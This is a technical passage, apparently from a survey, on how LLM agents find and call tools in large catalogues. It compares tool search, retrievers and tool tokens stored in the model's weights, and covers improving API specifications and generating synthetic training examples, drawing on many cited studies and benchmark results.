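A developer can also add search without special support from the model's provider. Microsoft's *Tool search: Finding the right tool at the right time* describes a system in the company's Foundry platform that gives the model two ordinary tools. One searches the catalogue, and the other calls whichever tool the model found. The second is necessary because many agent programs reject a call to any tool not on the initial list.

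### How tool search affects accuracy

Two companies have published accuracy before and after adding tool search. Anthropic tested its own models on internal tasks that use MCP tools. *Stacklok's MCP Optimizer vs Anthropic's Tool Search Tool* (Stacklok, 2025) reports how often three other models selected the right tool with and without Stacklok's product, which combines BM25 with embeddings.

| Model | All tools in the prompt | With tool search | Tested by |
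|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.6% | 93.4% | Stacklok |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.2% | 92.4% | Stacklok |
| gpt-oss-20B | 38% | 69.4% | Stacklok |

In each company's tests, the models that did worst with the full list of tools gained the most from search. Each company was testing its own search, and Stacklok points out that Anthropic's test data are not public.

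According to Daniel Vaughan's *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (2026), OpenAI tested tool search on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark with 36 servers. Tool search cut token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged.

Outside tests of Anthropic's tool search found many misses. In *We Threw 4,000 Tools at Anthropic's New Tool Search. Here's What Happened*, Gustin (2025) tried 25 everyday requests on a catalogue of 4,027 tools at Arcade. Regular-expression search included the right tool in its results for 14 requests, and BM25 search did so for 16 (64%). The misses included `Gmail_SendEmail` and `Slack_SendMessage`, two of the most common tools. One miss was hardly an error, since the search returned `Youtube_SearchForVideos` instead of `Youtube_SearchVideos`. With only 25 requests, BM25's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%.

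Stacklok's much larger test used a language model to write one request for each of 2,792 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had to find and select the tool each request was written for. With Anthropic's search, the right tool appeared in the results 48% of the time and Claude selected it 34% of the time. With Stacklok's product, the figures were 98% and 94%. Some of Anthropic's misses may be equivalent tools that the test counted as wrong, but the test used the same labels for both products, so this cannot explain most of the gap.

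Both tests come from competitors and date from December 2025, within weeks of the launch, so Anthropic may have improved its search since then. But the failures are good evidence that a capable model cannot make up for a weak search when it isn't given the tools' names at the start.

Microsoft's results also show that searching for tools lowers accuracy. On ToolRet, its search had a recall@10 of 46.0% for web tools, 39.6% for code and 41.4% for custom tools, compared with 24.6%, 28.2% and 32.4% for BM25. This was clearly better than BM25, but it still missed more than half of the labelled tools. Microsoft also found that adding better search terms to the tools raised accuracy on whole tasks by about 55%, to within about 4% of the accuracy with every tool in the prompt. If both figures are relative, accuracy before the change was about 62% of the accuracy with every tool in the prompt.

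*Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) points out that an agent can also stop searching after one failed attempt, before it reaches a useful tool. The paper proposes a method in which separate branches of the agent find and run tools independently, and the agent then adopts only the useful results.

Developers can reduce these risks by making the most important tools available without a search. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded at all times. Microsoft's system chooses these tools automatically from each user's history, and developers can add others by hand.

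### The catalogue in the model's weights

A model that has learned the catalogue can choose a tool without a retriever or a list of specifications. The best-known version of this approach is ToolGen, which gives each tool its own token and is the method Hathidara and colleagues based their models on. The model first learns to produce a tool's token from the tool's description, then from a user's request. When the model selects a tool, the software blocks every output that is not the name of a real tool.

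For ToolBench, one token per tool means adding nearly 47,000 tokens to a vocabulary that in Llama-3-8B has 128,256. *ToolWeaver* reduces the number by giving each tool a short sequence of codes. The method works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the tool's documentation into an embedding.
2. The software finds the closest vector in a "codebook" of *K* learned vectors. The position of that vector is the first code.
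3. It subtracts the vector from the embedding and matches the remainder against a second codebook to get the next code, and so on through *L* codebooks.

With *L* codebooks of *K* codes each, this needs only *L* × *K* new tokens to represent up to *K*^*L* tools. For example, two codebooks of 217 codes each could represent 217 × 217 = 47,089 tools with 434 new tokens.

ToolWeaver also brings together tools that agents often use in the same task. If *C*ᵤᵥ is the number of times that tools *u* and *v* appear together, and *C*ᵤᵤ and *C*ᵥᵥ are their total numbers of appearances, their similarity is

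*A*ᵤᵥ = *C*ᵤᵥ / √(*C*ᵤᵤ *C*ᵥᵥ)

The training adds a penalty of *A*ᵤᵥ ‖*z*ᵤ − *z*ᵥ‖² for each pair of tools, where *z*ᵤ and *z*ᵥ are the vectors that the tools' codes represent. The penalty is large when two tools often work together but have distant vectors. A weather tool and an air-quality tool may therefore share their first code, and what the model learns about one can help it use the other.

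The benefit appears mainly in complex tasks. On ToolBench requests that combine tools from different categories, ToolWeaver completed 52.2%, ToolGen 36.3%, and GPT-4o-mini with a separate retriever 24.9%. On single-tool tasks, the three were almost level, at 53.2%, 53.0% and 52.3%.

Adding so many tokens can damage the model's ordinary language ability. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts normal text, rose from 6.3 for the original Llama-3-8B to 104.5 for ToolGen and 25.4 for ToolWeaver. ToolWeaver's summaries were only slightly worse, with its score on one set of news articles falling from 85.4 to 85.1.

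These task results come from ToolBench's long, detailed requests. The ToolGen-style models that Hathidara and colleagues tested did far worse on short requests. The researchers also gave each model a tool's token and asked four-option and yes-or-no questions about what the tool does. They found that a model can retrieve tools well and still answer such questions poorly.

The Gemma3-4B version of ToolGen, which had scored 95.7% on ToolBench retrieval, answered 31.4% of the four-option questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. On the yes-or-no questions it scored exactly 50%. It had scored 55.4% on the four-option questions after the first training stage, before the second stage trained it to match requests to tools. The second stage apparently taught it to connect a style of request with a token, at the expense of information about the tool. With training on short requests, the score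 fell to 26.0%.

The loss is avoidable. Versions of Qwen3.5-4B with one token per tool kept scores of 62% to 74% on the four-option questions, although the model is about the same size. Training a small set of added weights while keeping most of the original weights fixed also preserved more knowledge in Gemma3-4B. *TRACE* (2026) makes preserving tool knowledge an explicit aim of training.

Splitting a tool's name into two tokens, one for the API and one for the endpoint, worked worse than using one token. On short requests, recall for Gemma3-4B was 27.1% with two tokens and 43.2% with one. In ToolWeaver's own tests, simple hierarchies also did not beat single tokens, so ToolWeaver's advantage probably comes from how it builds its codes.

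Hathidara and colleagues found that models that knew more about the tools after the first stage later retrieved better on short requests, with a correlation of 0.79 across 14 versions. They did not test whether poor knowledge of the tools makes an agent fail at whole tasks, but a model probably needs to know how two similar tools differ to choose well between them.

### When the catalogue changes

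Storing tools in the model's weights is the least flexible design. The model has no learned name for a new endpoint, and it may keep selecting a withdrawn one until someone updates the list of allowed names. ToolWeaver could in principle build a new tool's name from existing codes, and it completed 54.9% of single-tool tasks with tools unseen in training, compared with 45.4% for ToolGen. But the operator still has to assign the codes, and a tool that works very differently from the others will probably need more training.

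With a retriever, the operator embeds the new specification and adds it to the index. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* gives this as a reason to handle changes in the retrieval layer without changing the language model. A retriever trained on the old catalogue may rank unfamiliar tools less well, but it can return them immediately.

Changing a full list in the prompt is just as easy, but it can invalidate the provider's cache and make the next run more expensive. Tool search avoids this by adding definitions later in the conversation. However, in OpenAI's system, removing a tool that the model has already loaded breaks the cache from the point where the tool was added.

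### Matching the design to the agent

The size of the catalogue rules out some designs, but the choice also depends on the calling model and on what the operator can train. The limits below are approximate, so for a catalogue close to one of them, it is worth testing both designs on real requests.

| Catalogue size | Rate of change | Calling model | Control over training | Design to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
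| Fewer than 10 tools | Any | Any | None needed | List every tool |
| 10 to 50 | Slow | Large, current | None | List every tool, and compare with tool search |
| 10 to 50 | Slow | Small, open | Calling model | List every tool and train the model to use them |
| More than 10 | Any | Small, open | None, or retriever only | Retriever before the model |
| 50 to 10,000 | Any | Large, with hosted search | None | Hosted tool search, with the most-used tools always loaded |
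| More than 50, with permissions that differ by user | Fast | Large, with client-side search | Retriever, if needed | Client-side search with the operator's own retriever |
| More than 10,000 | Fast | Any | Retriever, if possible | Retriever, with planning first for multi-step requests |
| More than 10,000 | Very slow | Open | Full | Retriever, and compare with storage in the weights |

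## Writing the specifications that the retriever searches

A retriever can match a request only against the text of the specification, and users seldom word their requests the way API documentation does. *ToolDreamer*, by Sengupta, Zhou and colleagues, attributes much poor retrieval to this mismatch. An operator can reduce it by rewriting each request as it arrives or by improving the specifications once in advance.

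This is a poor specification for the film keywords endpoint:

```
GET /movie/{movie_id}/keywords
Purpose:     Keywords
Parameters:  movie_id
```

A better one explains what the keywords are, when someone would want them and where the id comes from:

```
GET /movie/{movie_id}/keywords
Purpose:     list the keywords for one film: its themes, subjects and setting
When to use: to find out what a film is about, or to tag films by topic
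Parameters:  movie_id   the film's numeric TMDB id, such as 278, not its title;
                        GET /search/movie returns it (required)
Output:      a list of keywords, each with its id and name
```

The two versions would probably match different requests:

| Request | Poor version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me the keywords for The Shawshank Redemption" | Match | Match |
| "What themes does The Shawshank Redemption deal with?" | Miss | Match |
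| "Tag these ten films by topic" | Miss | Match |
| "Find me films about prison" | Miss, correctly | Possible match, wrongly |

The last request needs the "discover" endpoint, which finds films by filters. Adding "not for finding films by topic" to the keywords specification would help the calling model but could make retrieval worse because BM25 counts shared words even when "not" comes before them.

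The improved text also doesn't help the retriever shortlist the search endpoint. To fix this, the search endpoint's own specification should mention that it supplies the film id other endpoints need. Software can also extract such dependencies from the documents and store them as a graph.

### How good real specifications are

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, assessed 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. ("Smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of a deeper flaw.) Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six points, and an average below 3 counted as a defect. These are the shares of descriptions with each defect:

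- limitations not stated: 89.8%
- no guidance on when or how to use the tool: 89.3%
- parameters not explained: 84.3%
- too short or incomplete: 79.1%
- examples missing or poor: 77.9%
- purpose unclear: 56.0%

Almost all of the descriptions (97.1%) had at least one defect. PayPal's official server, for example, describes its `create_invoice` tool only as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Official servers did no better than those run by volunteers.

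The 97.1% probably overstates the practical problem, since the scoring standard is at least three or four sentences even for a simple tool. The 56% with an unclear purpose matter more for retrieval. In a smaller check with a similar result, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tools are under-documented*, had a language model read 300 documents from ToolRet. The model classified 41.6% as lacking a clear statement of function or enough guidance on use.

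MCP lets providers write whatever they like in a description. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that the resulting mismatches between what an agent expects and what a server supports are common. Third parties can also word a description to make agents more likely to select their tool.

### Which fields to index

Tang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval*, divided specifications into four fields: description, parameters, response and examples of use. When they searched one field at a time, the description worked best and the examples came second. Parameters generally did worst, because a parameter list gives little context and many tools have a parameter called `id` or `page`.

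Lu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about examples. They added generated fields to the original text one at a time, then removed them one at a time from the full version. A description of the function and a note on when to use the tool helped most. Examples helped least and sometimes lowered the score, so the team dropped them.

The way each system uses the examples may explain the disagreement. Tang and colleagues compare them separately with a short statement of what the user wants. Lu and colleagues add them to one long text, where they can dilute the description.

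### One score per specification or one per field

The simplest index stores one embedding for the whole specification. The method of Tang and colleagues scores each field separately:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites every specification into the four fields.
2. When a request arrives, the model splits it into the functions it needs and writes a text to match each field.
3. The retriever scores each field. If the request needs several functions, a tool keeps its best score for any of them.
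4. The software combines the field scores into one score for each tool.

For a request *q* and a tool *t*, the combined score is

*S*(*q*, *t*) = Σ *w*_f *S*_f(*q*, *t*) + *b* − *P*(*q*, *t*)

Here *S*_f is the score for field *f*, *w*_f is that field's weight, and *b* is a constant. *P* is a penalty for parameters that the request doesn't seem to supply, with separate weights for required and optional ones. Training sets the weights by comparing correct tools with wrong ones.

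An ablation, which tests a system with parts removed, shows where the improvement comes from. These are NDCG@10 scores on three benchmarks, all with the same small embedding model:

| What the retriever compares | ToolBench | APIGen | APIBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request and original specification | 27.9 | 71.3 | 61.1 |
| Original request and standardised specification, as one text | 29.4 | 64.8 | 57.7 |
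| Original request and standardised fields, with learned weights | 42.3 | 80.4 | 60.1 |
| Rewritten request and standardised fields, with equal weights | 50.7 | 84.7 | 71.4 |
| Full method | 54.1 | 85.2 | 72.4 |

Putting specifications into a standard format lowered the score on two benchmarks when the retriever still treated each specification as one text. Scoring the fields separately helped a great deal on two benchmarks, and rewriting the request helped on all three. Learned weights scored only 0.5 to 3.4 points higher than equal weights, so an operator without labelled requests can start with a plain average. The parameter penalty made almost no difference on ToolBench and APIGen and added 1.7 points on APIBank.

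Better retrieval also led to more completed tasks. On StableToolBench, a version of ToolBench with simulated APIs, the same calling model's solve rate was 5.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher with this method than with whole-document retrieval, depending on the retriever. The method requires one extra language model run per request.

### Adding past requests to the index

An agent's logs contain real requests matched with the tools that handled them, and these look like ideal examples to index. The drawback is that new tools have none. Chakraborty (2026), in *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval*, measured how often a correct tool reached the top five on StableToolBench:

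| Index | Tools without past requests | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 73.3% | 65.8% |
| Past requests added as extra entries | 40.0% | 80.1% |
| Documentation and past requests scored separately | 78.5% | 80.5% |

When past requests are added as extra entries, a tool's rank depends on its best-matching entry, so a tool with 20 past requests has 21 chances to match, while a new tool has one. The number of entries is only part of the cause, because appending a single past request to each used tool's documentation, with no extra entries, still cut the rate for unused tools to 42.9%. Text written like a request may resemble other requests, whatever tool it belongs to.

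Separate scoring avoids most of the harm. Let *a* be the request's similarity to the tool's documentation and *u* its highest similarity to any of the tool's past requests. The score is

- (1 − *w*) *z*(*a*) + *w* *z*(*u*) for a tool with past requests
- *z*(*a*) for a tool without any

The function *z* subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, which puts both kinds of score on a common scale. The weight *w* was 0.5 in this test. On TOUCAN, a catalogue of 2,159 MCP tools, separate scoring again protected the unused tools but kept only about 57% of the gain for the others, so the better choice depends on how many requests need new tools.

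A language model can also invent requests for every tool. *Re-Invoke* (2024) generates several requests from each document and stores a copy of the document with each one. Chakraborty tried a simplified version with one invented request per tool, which lowered the rate for unused tools to about 66% and left the rate for the others unchanged. This suggests that a single invented request adds little, though it did not test the full *Re-Invoke* method.

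### Expanding thin specifications with a language model

Lu and colleagues used language models to expand every document in the ToolRet benchmark, producing Tool-DE. One model wrote the new fields from the existing document and had to leave out any field the document didn't support. A second model checked the results for invented content, and GPT-4o rewrote the roughly 1.5% of documents that failed. People then checked 100 of the rewritten documents and found no errors, but they did not check those the second model had passed.

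The expansion added only 46 tokens to an average document of 132. The benefit was small for retrievers without extra training. NDCG@10 rose from 36.4 to 39.4 for BM25, which gains directly from more words to match, and from 41.1 to 43.5 for the embedding model GritLM-7B. The stronger Qwen3-Embedding-8B stayed at 46.2, and its recall@10 fell slightly. One other model got worse.

Expansion helped more when the retriever was trained on expanded documents. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 52.2 when trained and tested on expanded text, and 49.2 when trained and tested on the original text.

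IBM's ACE system takes an OpenAPI file and infers missing descriptions from an endpoint's path, method, parameter names and constraints (Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs*). It can enrich the tool description alone, add parameter descriptions, or add both parameter descriptions and example values.

One test of retrieval used 86 APIs of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Enriching the tool and parameter descriptions raised the share of requests with the right tool in the top three results from 71.3% to 81.7%, or 17 more requests out of 164. The share with the right tool in the top 20 rose only from 97.0% to 98.2%. Enriching the descriptions is therefore most useful when the shortlist is very short. It made little difference on 42 sales APIs where retrieval was already good, and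 adding example values slightly lowered the scores there.

In a separate trial with 46 IT tools and 600 requests, ACE's descriptions improved tool selection and calling by 27% over descriptions that only repeated each tool's name. ACE's descriptions worked about as well as those that developers had carefully written and tested.

### When fuller descriptions help the calling model

Text that helps the retriever can make the model that reads the shortlist less accurate. With all the Kubernetes tools in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Granite model chose correctly 71.8% of the time with the original descriptions but only 59.2% to 65.3% with enriched ones. The larger Llama-70B did slightly better with enriched text, and its rate of incorrect parameters fell from 19.1% to 12.0% when the text included parameter descriptions and examples.

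Hasan and colleagues tested fuller tool descriptions on complete tasks. A language model filled in the missing parts of the descriptions, using results the researchers had collected by running the tools. Four models then attempted MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains. Task success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the number of steps rose by a median of 67.46%. Success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and domain.

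The declines are less worrying than that percentage suggests. Three of the four are a difference of only one task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 went from 15 to 10 correct answers out of 55 web searches, but the researchers had also replaced the search server used in the original benchmark.

It is also uncertain how many extra steps the expanded descriptions cause, because for three of the four models, the figures for the original descriptions came from an earlier publication. The researchers ran both versions only for Qwen3-Next-80B, which received shorter additions without parameter explanations or examples. Its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2%, and its average number of steps fell from 9.5 to 7.0. But the researchers also report that 74% of this model's tasks took more steps, which is hard to reconcile with the lower average.

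The gains were largest in finance, at 15 to 32.5 points for every model. Details missing from a description can matter. For example, the description of a Yahoo Finance tool requires either a period or "start and end" but doesn't give the names or format of the date parameters, so a model asked about last March may request several years of prices.

Removing the examples from the fuller descriptions caused no significant loss in any domain or model, but no single shorter version worked best everywhere. It is sensible to state the purpose, the conditions for use, the important limits and the exact parameter formats, and to leave out long examples unless they improve results. The operator should compare the old and new descriptions on real tasks, counting steps as well as successes, and keep the longer text only where the improvement is large enough to justify it.

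The retriever and the calling model can read different texts. Tang and colleagues recommend searching the rewritten specifications but giving the calling model the original documentation, which preserves all the details and avoids errors introduced by rewriting. If the original lacks the detail needed for a correct call, it needs improving too.

### APIs without usable documentation

Some APIs have no documentation to improve. *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty, 2025) tested whether an agent could learn such APIs from example calls. Each example contained a task, the steps already taken and the next function call. The examples came from successful runs by agents that had the original documentation.

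The agent received either the examples themselves, documentation that a language model had written from them, or that documentation with the example calls attached. These are the success rates on the retail tasks of τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, with five examples per function:

| What the agent received | o3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 48.5% | 42.1% | 54.6% |
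| Generated documentation | 10.4% | 35.3% | 27.7% |
| Generated documentation with example calls | 41.0% | 56.6% | 58.2% |
| Original documentation | 78.6% | 69.1% | 86.3% |

On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, o3-mini did better with examples (41.5%) than with the original documentation (24.2%). But the test tasks closely resembled those in the examples, so the agent could often copy a familiar pattern.

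Most of the problems involved parameters. The generated documents included some parameters that didn't exist and left out others that did. Listing the parameters that appeared in the examples, and telling the model to describe only those, solved this for most models. Some documents still included an instruction to add a time zone to dates, which made the call fail. Some also described optional parameters as required. This happened more often with more examples, perhaps because the model assumed that frequently used parameters were required.

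The most damaging omission was that none of the generated documents mentioned that order numbers in τ-Bench must begin with "#". When the agent left out the "#", the API returned "Order not found", with no hint about the format. The researchers also let the agent practise and had a language model assess its calls, but the assessor sometimes marked correct calls as wrong. In two trials, the resulting guidelines included an instruction to remove the "#". Explicitly instructing the agent to include it raised the success rate from 10% to 49%.

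More examples did not solve the problem. With 25 or more per function, every model that received the examples directly scored zero on τ-Bench because they no longer fit in its context window. Newer models have larger context windows, but they would still have to infer the format rules.

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) presents ToolObserver, which starts without documentation and writes tool descriptions through trial and error. An agent attempts tasks with the tools, a separate reasoning model analyzes the results and updates the descriptions, and the agent tries again with the new versions. Repeated attempts can correct a wrong description, but trying an API that can cancel orders or send emails requires a test environment where mistakes have no real consequences.

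## Generating training examples from API documents

An operator needs example requests as well as specifications to train a retriever or a calling model. The retriever learns from pairs of a request and the specification of one API required to answer it. The film keywords request gives two pairs, one with the search endpoint and one with the keywords endpoint. The calling model learns from the whole solution, including the request, the calls in order, the output of each call and the final answer.

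An operator setting up a new agent rarely has records of requests paired with the correct API calls, and paying people to write thousands of them is expensive. Researchers therefore use language models to generate examples from the existing API documentation. In instruction-first generation, the model writes a request and then works out which calls would fulfill it. In call-first generation, the software runs the calls, and the model then writes a request that they would fulfill.

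### Writing the request first

ToolBench, which Qin and colleagues built in 2023, is an early instruction-first dataset that many later projects reused. ChatGPT did nearly all the writing:

1. The team collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI and kept 16,464 after removing the unreliable ones, such as those that returned errors.
2. The software sampled a few APIs at a time. For requests that combine tools, it picked two to five tools from the same RapidAPI category or collection, because tools picked at random rarely fit into one natural request.
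3. ChatGPT read the documentation of the sampled APIs and three example requests by human experts. It wrote new requests and listed which of the sampled APIs each one needed.
4. The software discarded any request whose list included an API outside the sample. This left nearly 200,000 pairs of a request and its relevant APIs, which the team used to train the retriever.
5. ChatGPT tried to solve each request by calling the real APIs, with the search procedure that let it back out of failed attempts. The team kept only the successful attempts, which gave 126,486 solution paths for training the calling model.

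In a trial, ChatGPT solved 35.3% of requests in a single attempt and 63.8% with the search, which let it go back. Repeating single attempts until they cost as much as the search raised the rate only to 44.5%. Even with the search, roughly 36% of the requests in the final run ended without a solution path.

A path that passed was not always correct. Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Matters*, had ChatGPT check 125,000 ToolBench examples against six criteria. ChatGPT flagged at least one error in 84.0% of them, and argument values that didn't fit the request in 47.9%. In one example, the user asks about the weather in "a specific location" without naming it, and the recorded call looks up San Francisco.

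The 47.9% is probably too high. On 50 examples that people also labelled, only 63% of the argument errors that ChatGPT reported were real, although it caught 92% of the real ones. Correcting for both rates gives about 33%. The same correction lowers the 84.0% only to about 79%.

Removing the faulty examples helped more than having a large dataset. A small LLaMA model trained on 10,000 examples that met all six criteria passed 52% of a hand-corrected test set. The same model passed 45% after training on 73,000 unfiltered examples and 35% after training on 10,000 random ones.

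Min and colleagues raise another problem, which filtering doesn't solve. Instruction-first generation depends on the generator already being able to turn a request into calls, which is the skill that the training should improve. If the generator never searches for the id that the keywords endpoint needs, it will fail on every request of this kind, and the filter will remove the examples that could have taught the skill. Human checkers can't restore them, because they see only the examples that pass the filter. A strong generator's examples can still teach a weaker model, but a model gains little from examples that it could already solve.

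A search can raise this limit by letting the generator solve requests that it would fail in one attempt. When both used the search, the model that Qin and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's solutions completed 66.7% of tasks, slightly more than ChatGPT's 64.8%.

### Running the calls first

GOAT, which Min and colleagues first posted in October 2025, reverses the order. The generator never has to solve a request, because the calls exist before the request does. The difficulty is to find out which APIs work together, so the pipeline first builds a graph of links between them:

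1. A language model reads each API's documentation and describes its parameters and its output.
2. The software links the output of every API to every parameter of every other API. Each link stands for the possibility that the output can supply the parameter, and most links are wrong at this point.
3. An embedding model compares the two descriptions on each link, and the software drops the links with very low similarity. For TMDB the threshold is only 0.05, because this cheap step should remove only the hopeless cases.
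4. The language model reads the documentation of both APIs and judges whether the link makes sense. If it does, the model also writes down why.
5. The language model invents arguments for the first API and the software runs the call. The model uses the output to fill in a call to the second API, then checks that this call works and follows sensibly from the first.
6. The software picks connected groups of up to four APIs and puts each group in an order that respects the links.
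7. The software runs each group. For a linked parameter, the language model takes the value from an earlier output, guided by the explanation from step 4. It makes up the other values, and it describes each call in a sentence.
8. The language model condenses these sentences into one user request and writes the final answer.

Llama-3-70B, an open model, did all the work that needed a language model.

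For the film catalogue, step 2 links the outputs of both `GET /search/movie` and `GET /search/keyword` to the `movie_id` parameter of the keywords endpoint. Both links could pass the embedding filter. In step 4 the model should reject the second link, because `GET /search/keyword` returns keyword ids, not film ids. If it doesn't, the call in step 5 may still succeed with the wrong id, and the model's final check would have to catch the mistake.

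The correct link leads to this training example, condensed here:

```
Request:   Get the keywords for movie 'The Shawshank Redemption'
           released in 1994.
Call 1:    GET /search/movie
           query "The Shawshank Redemption", year 1994,
           region "US", include_adult false
Output 1:  a list of films, including one with id 278
Call 2:    GET /movie/{movie_id}/keywords
           movie_id 278
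Output 2:  a list of keywords
Answer:    prison, friendship, corruption and others
```

The calls are real and the answer is right, but the request doesn't mention the region or adult films. Those values come from step 7, and the model left them out when it condensed the request in step 8. A calling model trained on this record learns to add `region "US"` for a user who never specified a country.

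For TMDB, the pipeline produced 8,570 examples for the calling model and 33,169 pairs for the retriever. That is nearly four pairs per example, so most of the groups probably contain four APIs. By contrast, about two thirds of the TMDB test requests from Song and colleagues need only two calls.

### What the filters throw away

Min and colleagues labelled 500 links by hand to test the filters. In this table, precision is the share of the remaining links that are valid, and recall is the share of all valid links that remain. The last two columns show these figures as counts for a catalogue with 100 valid links.

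| After filtering by | Precision | Recall | Valid links left | Wrong links left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.25 | 0.92 | 92 | 276 |
| The model's judgement | 0.59 | 0.42 | 42 | 29 |
| Running the calls | 0.90 | 0.36 | 36 | 4 |

The final graph contains few wrong links, but it is missing 64 of the 100 valid ones. Fifty of those were lost when the language model judged the documentation.

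Each lost link removes every training example that would have used it. If the link from the film search to the keywords endpoint is lost, no example will show that a keywords request starts with a search. The calling model may still learn to search first from examples with other film endpoints, but the retriever gets no pair that connects a keywords request with the search endpoint. Longer chains are more likely to be lost because they need more links. If the filters removed links independently, only 13% of valid three-API chains, which need two links, and 5% of valid four-API chains, which need three, would survive.

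The objection to instruction-first data therefore applies here too, in a milder form. The links the language model fails to recognise are probably the less obvious ones, which an agent most needs to learn. With a catalogue of 54 APIs, an operator could recover some of these links by manually checking the rejected ones for the most important endpoints.

### How the two orders compare

Min and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B, an older open model, on data of each kind. They tested it on RestBench, which consists of the 100 TMDB requests and another 57 for the music service Spotify. These are the shares of requests that the agent completed:

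| Test set | Instruction-first | Call-first | Extra requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMDB (100 requests) | 5.0% | 7.0% | 2 |
| Spotify (57 requests) | 17.5% | 28.1% | 6 |

The advantage is eight requests out of 157, and each figure comes from a single run, so a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

The team also compared GOAT's data with ToolBench's, this time using Llama-3-8B. The model trained on GOAT's data completed 12.0% of the TMDB requests and 21.1% of the Spotify requests, compared with 5.0% and 10.5% for the model trained on ToolBench's. But GOAT had generated its data from the TMDB and Spotify APIs, while ToolBench's data came from other APIs. When GOAT's data also came from other APIs, the model completed 10.0% and 14.0%. Much of the advantage on Spotify evidently came from training on the APIs being tested, not from the order of generation.

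There is better evidence that call-first generation wastes less work. *ToolGrad* (Zhou, Uehara and colleagues, 2025) builds a sequence of calls over ten rounds. In each round, a language model looks through 50 APIs and proposes up to three, other models try them, and the software adds the most useful one to the sequence. The request is written after the sequence is complete. This method produced a usable example 99.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for ToolBench's method. Its examples also needed more tool calls on average (3.4 against 2.1), although the pipeline made fewer calls to produce them (20.0 against 34.3).

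Keeping only calls that worked almost guarantees a high yield, so the 99.8% doesn't measure quality. On ToolBench's hardest group of requests, Gemma models trained on 500 ToolGrad examples matched or beat the same models trained on ToolBench. But the two sets of models also planned their calls differently, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

### When the request doesn't match the calls

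Running the API calls before writing the request guarantees that the outputs are real, but the request may still not match those outputs or may leave out information needed to reproduce the calls.

In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found many such mismatches when they applied call-first generation to 993 tools on 240 public MCP servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the tools by following a graph of plausible links between them, then wrote tasks based on the results. The graph was needed because, in a pilot without one, the model tried unrelated tools one after another and practically every task became a single lookup.

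A language model then judged the 9,275 candidate tasks and accepted 5,144. Human annotators checked 50 of the accepted tasks without knowing the model's decisions. The tool outputs fully supported the recorded answer in 80% of the 50, and 78% of the 50 met that condition and also had clear instructions and only one defensible answer. Of 50 rejected tasks, 38% met the same three conditions, so the model probably rejected around 1,500 good tasks.

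The work cost about $47,000, or $9 per accepted task. The researchers left out every server that required a login or kept information between calls, because they needed reproducible results. This excluded many of the tools people want an agent to use, such as those that edit a calendar or send an email from the user's account.

An operator who can't safely run the real APIs can still choose the functions before writing the request. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolLoop*, first choose which functions an example should use, then have a language model write a request for them, and then have it fill in the arguments. They check the result of each stage with fixed rules and a second language model, without running any tools. If a check finds a fault, the first model gets a description of it and up to three chances to correct it.

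The team measured the value of these checks by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and testing it on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL):

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.1% |
| Generated examples without checks | 80.0% |
| Faulty examples discarded | 82.6% |
| Faulty examples corrected | 86.4% |

Training on unchecked examples made the model worse, and discarding the faulty ones little more than restored its original performance. Correcting them helped much more, perhaps because examples that fail a check tend to be difficult ones, which a filter would remove. The corrected dataset was presumably also larger than the filtered one, since both started from the same number of attempts. Some of the functions came from BFCL, the test benchmark, but accuracy was still 86.1% when the team excluded those that overlapped with the test.

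Writing the request needed correction most often, in 18.1% of the examples in the final dataset, compared with 7.0% when the model filled in the arguments. A request could read well and still omit a required detail or imply an extra call. The pipeline covers only calls that don't depend on each other, so it could not produce the film keywords example, in which the second call needs the id from the first.

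### Varying the wording and the argument values

More examples don't help if they all look alike. When Zhou and colleagues increased their dataset from 100 examples to 2,000, the trained model's accuracy on BFCL first rose and then fell. They attribute the drop to repetition. The pipeline generates each example without reference to the others, so it keeps producing similar uses of the same tools.

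Argument values repeat too, because a language model asked for a film title will probably choose a famous one such as "The Shawshank Redemption" or "Titanic". In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in ToolACE, a widely used dataset of function calls, where US dollars dominate the currency values. Training on such data gives a model few examples of unusual values.

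Their remedy is to measure how much each new item would add to the variety of the dataset. If *D* is a measure of variety and *E* is the set of items so far, the score of a candidate *c* is

gain(*c*) = *D*(*E* ∪ {*c*}) − *D*(*E*)

A film title that resembles earlier ones adds little and gets a low score. The method uses this score twice for each example, first for the argument values and then for the request:

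1. The software groups similar parameters from different functions, such as all those that take a city name, so that it can track which values it has already used.
2. It picks a function. A language model proposes values for each parameter, and the software selects those that add the most variety. A check removes unrealistic combinations.
3. The language model writes several possible requests for the finished call. A filter removes any that are unrealistic or don't match the call.
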